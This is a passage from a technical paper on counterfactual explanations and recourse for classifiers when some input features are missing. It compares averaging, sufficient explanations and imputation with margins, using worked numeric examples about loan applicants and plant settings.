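Most explanations in this line of work are "sufficient" explanations, which identify known features that are enough to support a prediction, as in *What to Expect of Classifiers?* and *Probabilistic Sufficient Explanations* (2021). None of these papers computes a recourse action from an expected prediction.

The closest work is Koopman and Renooij's *Persuasive Contrastive Explanations for Bayesian Networks*. A Bayesian network is a probabilistic model that can infer an outcome when only some of its variables are known. To explain why the network inferred one outcome instead of another, Koopman and Renooij combine a sufficient explanation with a counterfactual explanation, which is a smallest set of different observations that would have led to the other outcome.

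However, observing a higher value of a feature is different from raising it. The four earlier applicants were at (1, 0.9), (1.2, 1.1), (3, 3) and (4, 3), so their two features tend to be high or low together. When the second feature is 1, a regression on these applicants puts the missing first feature at about 1.1. A method that looks for the value of the second feature at which the expected sum reaches 4 would find 1.86, because the regression then puts the first feature at 2.14. It would therefore recommend a rise of 0.86. But raising the second feature does not raise the first, so the applicant at (1, 1) would end with a sum of only 2.86. If the method had kept its estimate of 1.1 for the first feature, it would have recommended a rise of 1.9.

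A counterfactual method therefore has to estimate the missing values from the *original* record and then apply the action. The probability that the action succeeds is the expected validity that Kanamori and colleagues defined. An exact method would work like ARMIN but compute this probability exactly under the model, instead of estimating it as a share of sampled completions.

Reversing the averaged verdict is also too weak a goal. If the missing value lies between 0 and 4, an increase of 1 raises the expected prediction to 50%, which changes the verdict to an acceptance, but the advice fails for half of the possible values. Averaging scores instead of decisions can be even more misleading. If the classifier gives 40% of the completions a score of 0.9 and the rest a score of 0.3, the average is 0.54, although it would accept only 40% of them. *Probabilistic Sufficient Explanations* also uses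 the same-decision probability, which is the chance that the decision would stay the same if the missing features became known. This probability is based on decisions rather than scores, so it is closer to the measure needed for recourse.

Averaging over missing inputs is also different from measuring a model's confidence. *Uncertainty Quantification as a Principled Foundation for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Sokol, Thies and Hüllermeier, 2025) builds counterfactuals from two kinds of uncertainty about the prediction: randomness in the outcome, and a lack of training data near the input. This can steer the search towards points where the model is reliable. But even if the model is completely confident about (2, 2), an applicant whose record is wrong can follow the advice and end up at (1, 2).

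### Obstacles to using a native answer

Specifying the range or distribution of the missing values may be harder than exact computation. Each query covers one applicant and usually only a few missing features. Faster solvers make exact computation feasible for more models, but cannot supply that range or distribution. If the lender assumes the missing value is between 0.5 and 2 when it is really 0.2, the rise of 2.5, which works for every value in the assumed range, fails. Native reasoning at least makes the assumption explicit, so an applicant who knows their value is lower can see that the advice doesn't apply to them.

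Sometimes no single action works for every value in the range. Suppose a plant runs properly only if the sum of two settings is between 4 and 5. The first is unknown but between 0.5 and 2, and the second is 1. If the first is 0.5, the second must rise by at least 2.5, but if the first is 2, the second can rise by at most 2. A native method can detect this conflict and recommend raising the second setting by 2.5 if the first is at most 1.5, and by 1.5 otherwise. An operator who cannot read the first setting cannot use this conditional answer, and would have to repair the sensor or accept some risk of failure.

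Conditional answers can also become too long to use. Three missing values with four relevant ranges each could produce 64 cases. A linear classifier avoids this because only the weighted sum of the missing values matters, but a decision tree or neural network may not reduce to such a simple rule. A lender could instead report one action that always works and an easier one that works under a simple condition, or use the full list of cases to decide which missing value to ask for.

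### Is a good estimate with a margin enough?

For many classifiers, filling in a carefully chosen estimate gives the same advice as native reasoning. If a higher value of the missing feature never hurts the applicant, the lowest possible value is the worst case for every action. In the running example, filling in the lowest value, 0.5, and running an ordinary exact search gives a rise of 2.5, the same answer as native reasoning. Filling in the midpoint, 1.25, and adding a margin of 0.75 also gives 2.5.

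This also works for a chosen success rate. If all values between 0.5 and 2 are equally likely, three quarters of them exceed 0.875, so filling in 0.875 gives a rise of 2.125 that works 75% of the time. Existing software can do this quickly, and a better imputation model would narrow the range and reduce the margin. In the 2026 comparison, changing how the gaps were filled often helped more than changing the counterfactual method, which supports putting effort into imputation.

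But this argument depends on choosing the estimate or the margin for each record by working out which values are possible and how they affect the decision, which is already most of native reasoning. With a fixed margin for everyone, applicants with complete records would be told to change more than they need to, and some applicants with blanks would be told to change too little.

The shortcut also fails when no value is the worst case for every action. In the plant example, filling in 1.25 gives a rise of 1.75, which is too small if the first setting is below 1.25. Adding a margin of 0.75 fixes that, but the rise is then too large if the setting is above 1.5. No margin works for the whole range, and a method given only the filled-in value cannot detect the problem.

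Filling in a missing value with an estimate also hides whether the decision depends on that value. With two classes, the lender could check this with two solver queries before rejecting anyone. If the decision does depend on the missing value, asking for it would be more useful than any advice about how to change.
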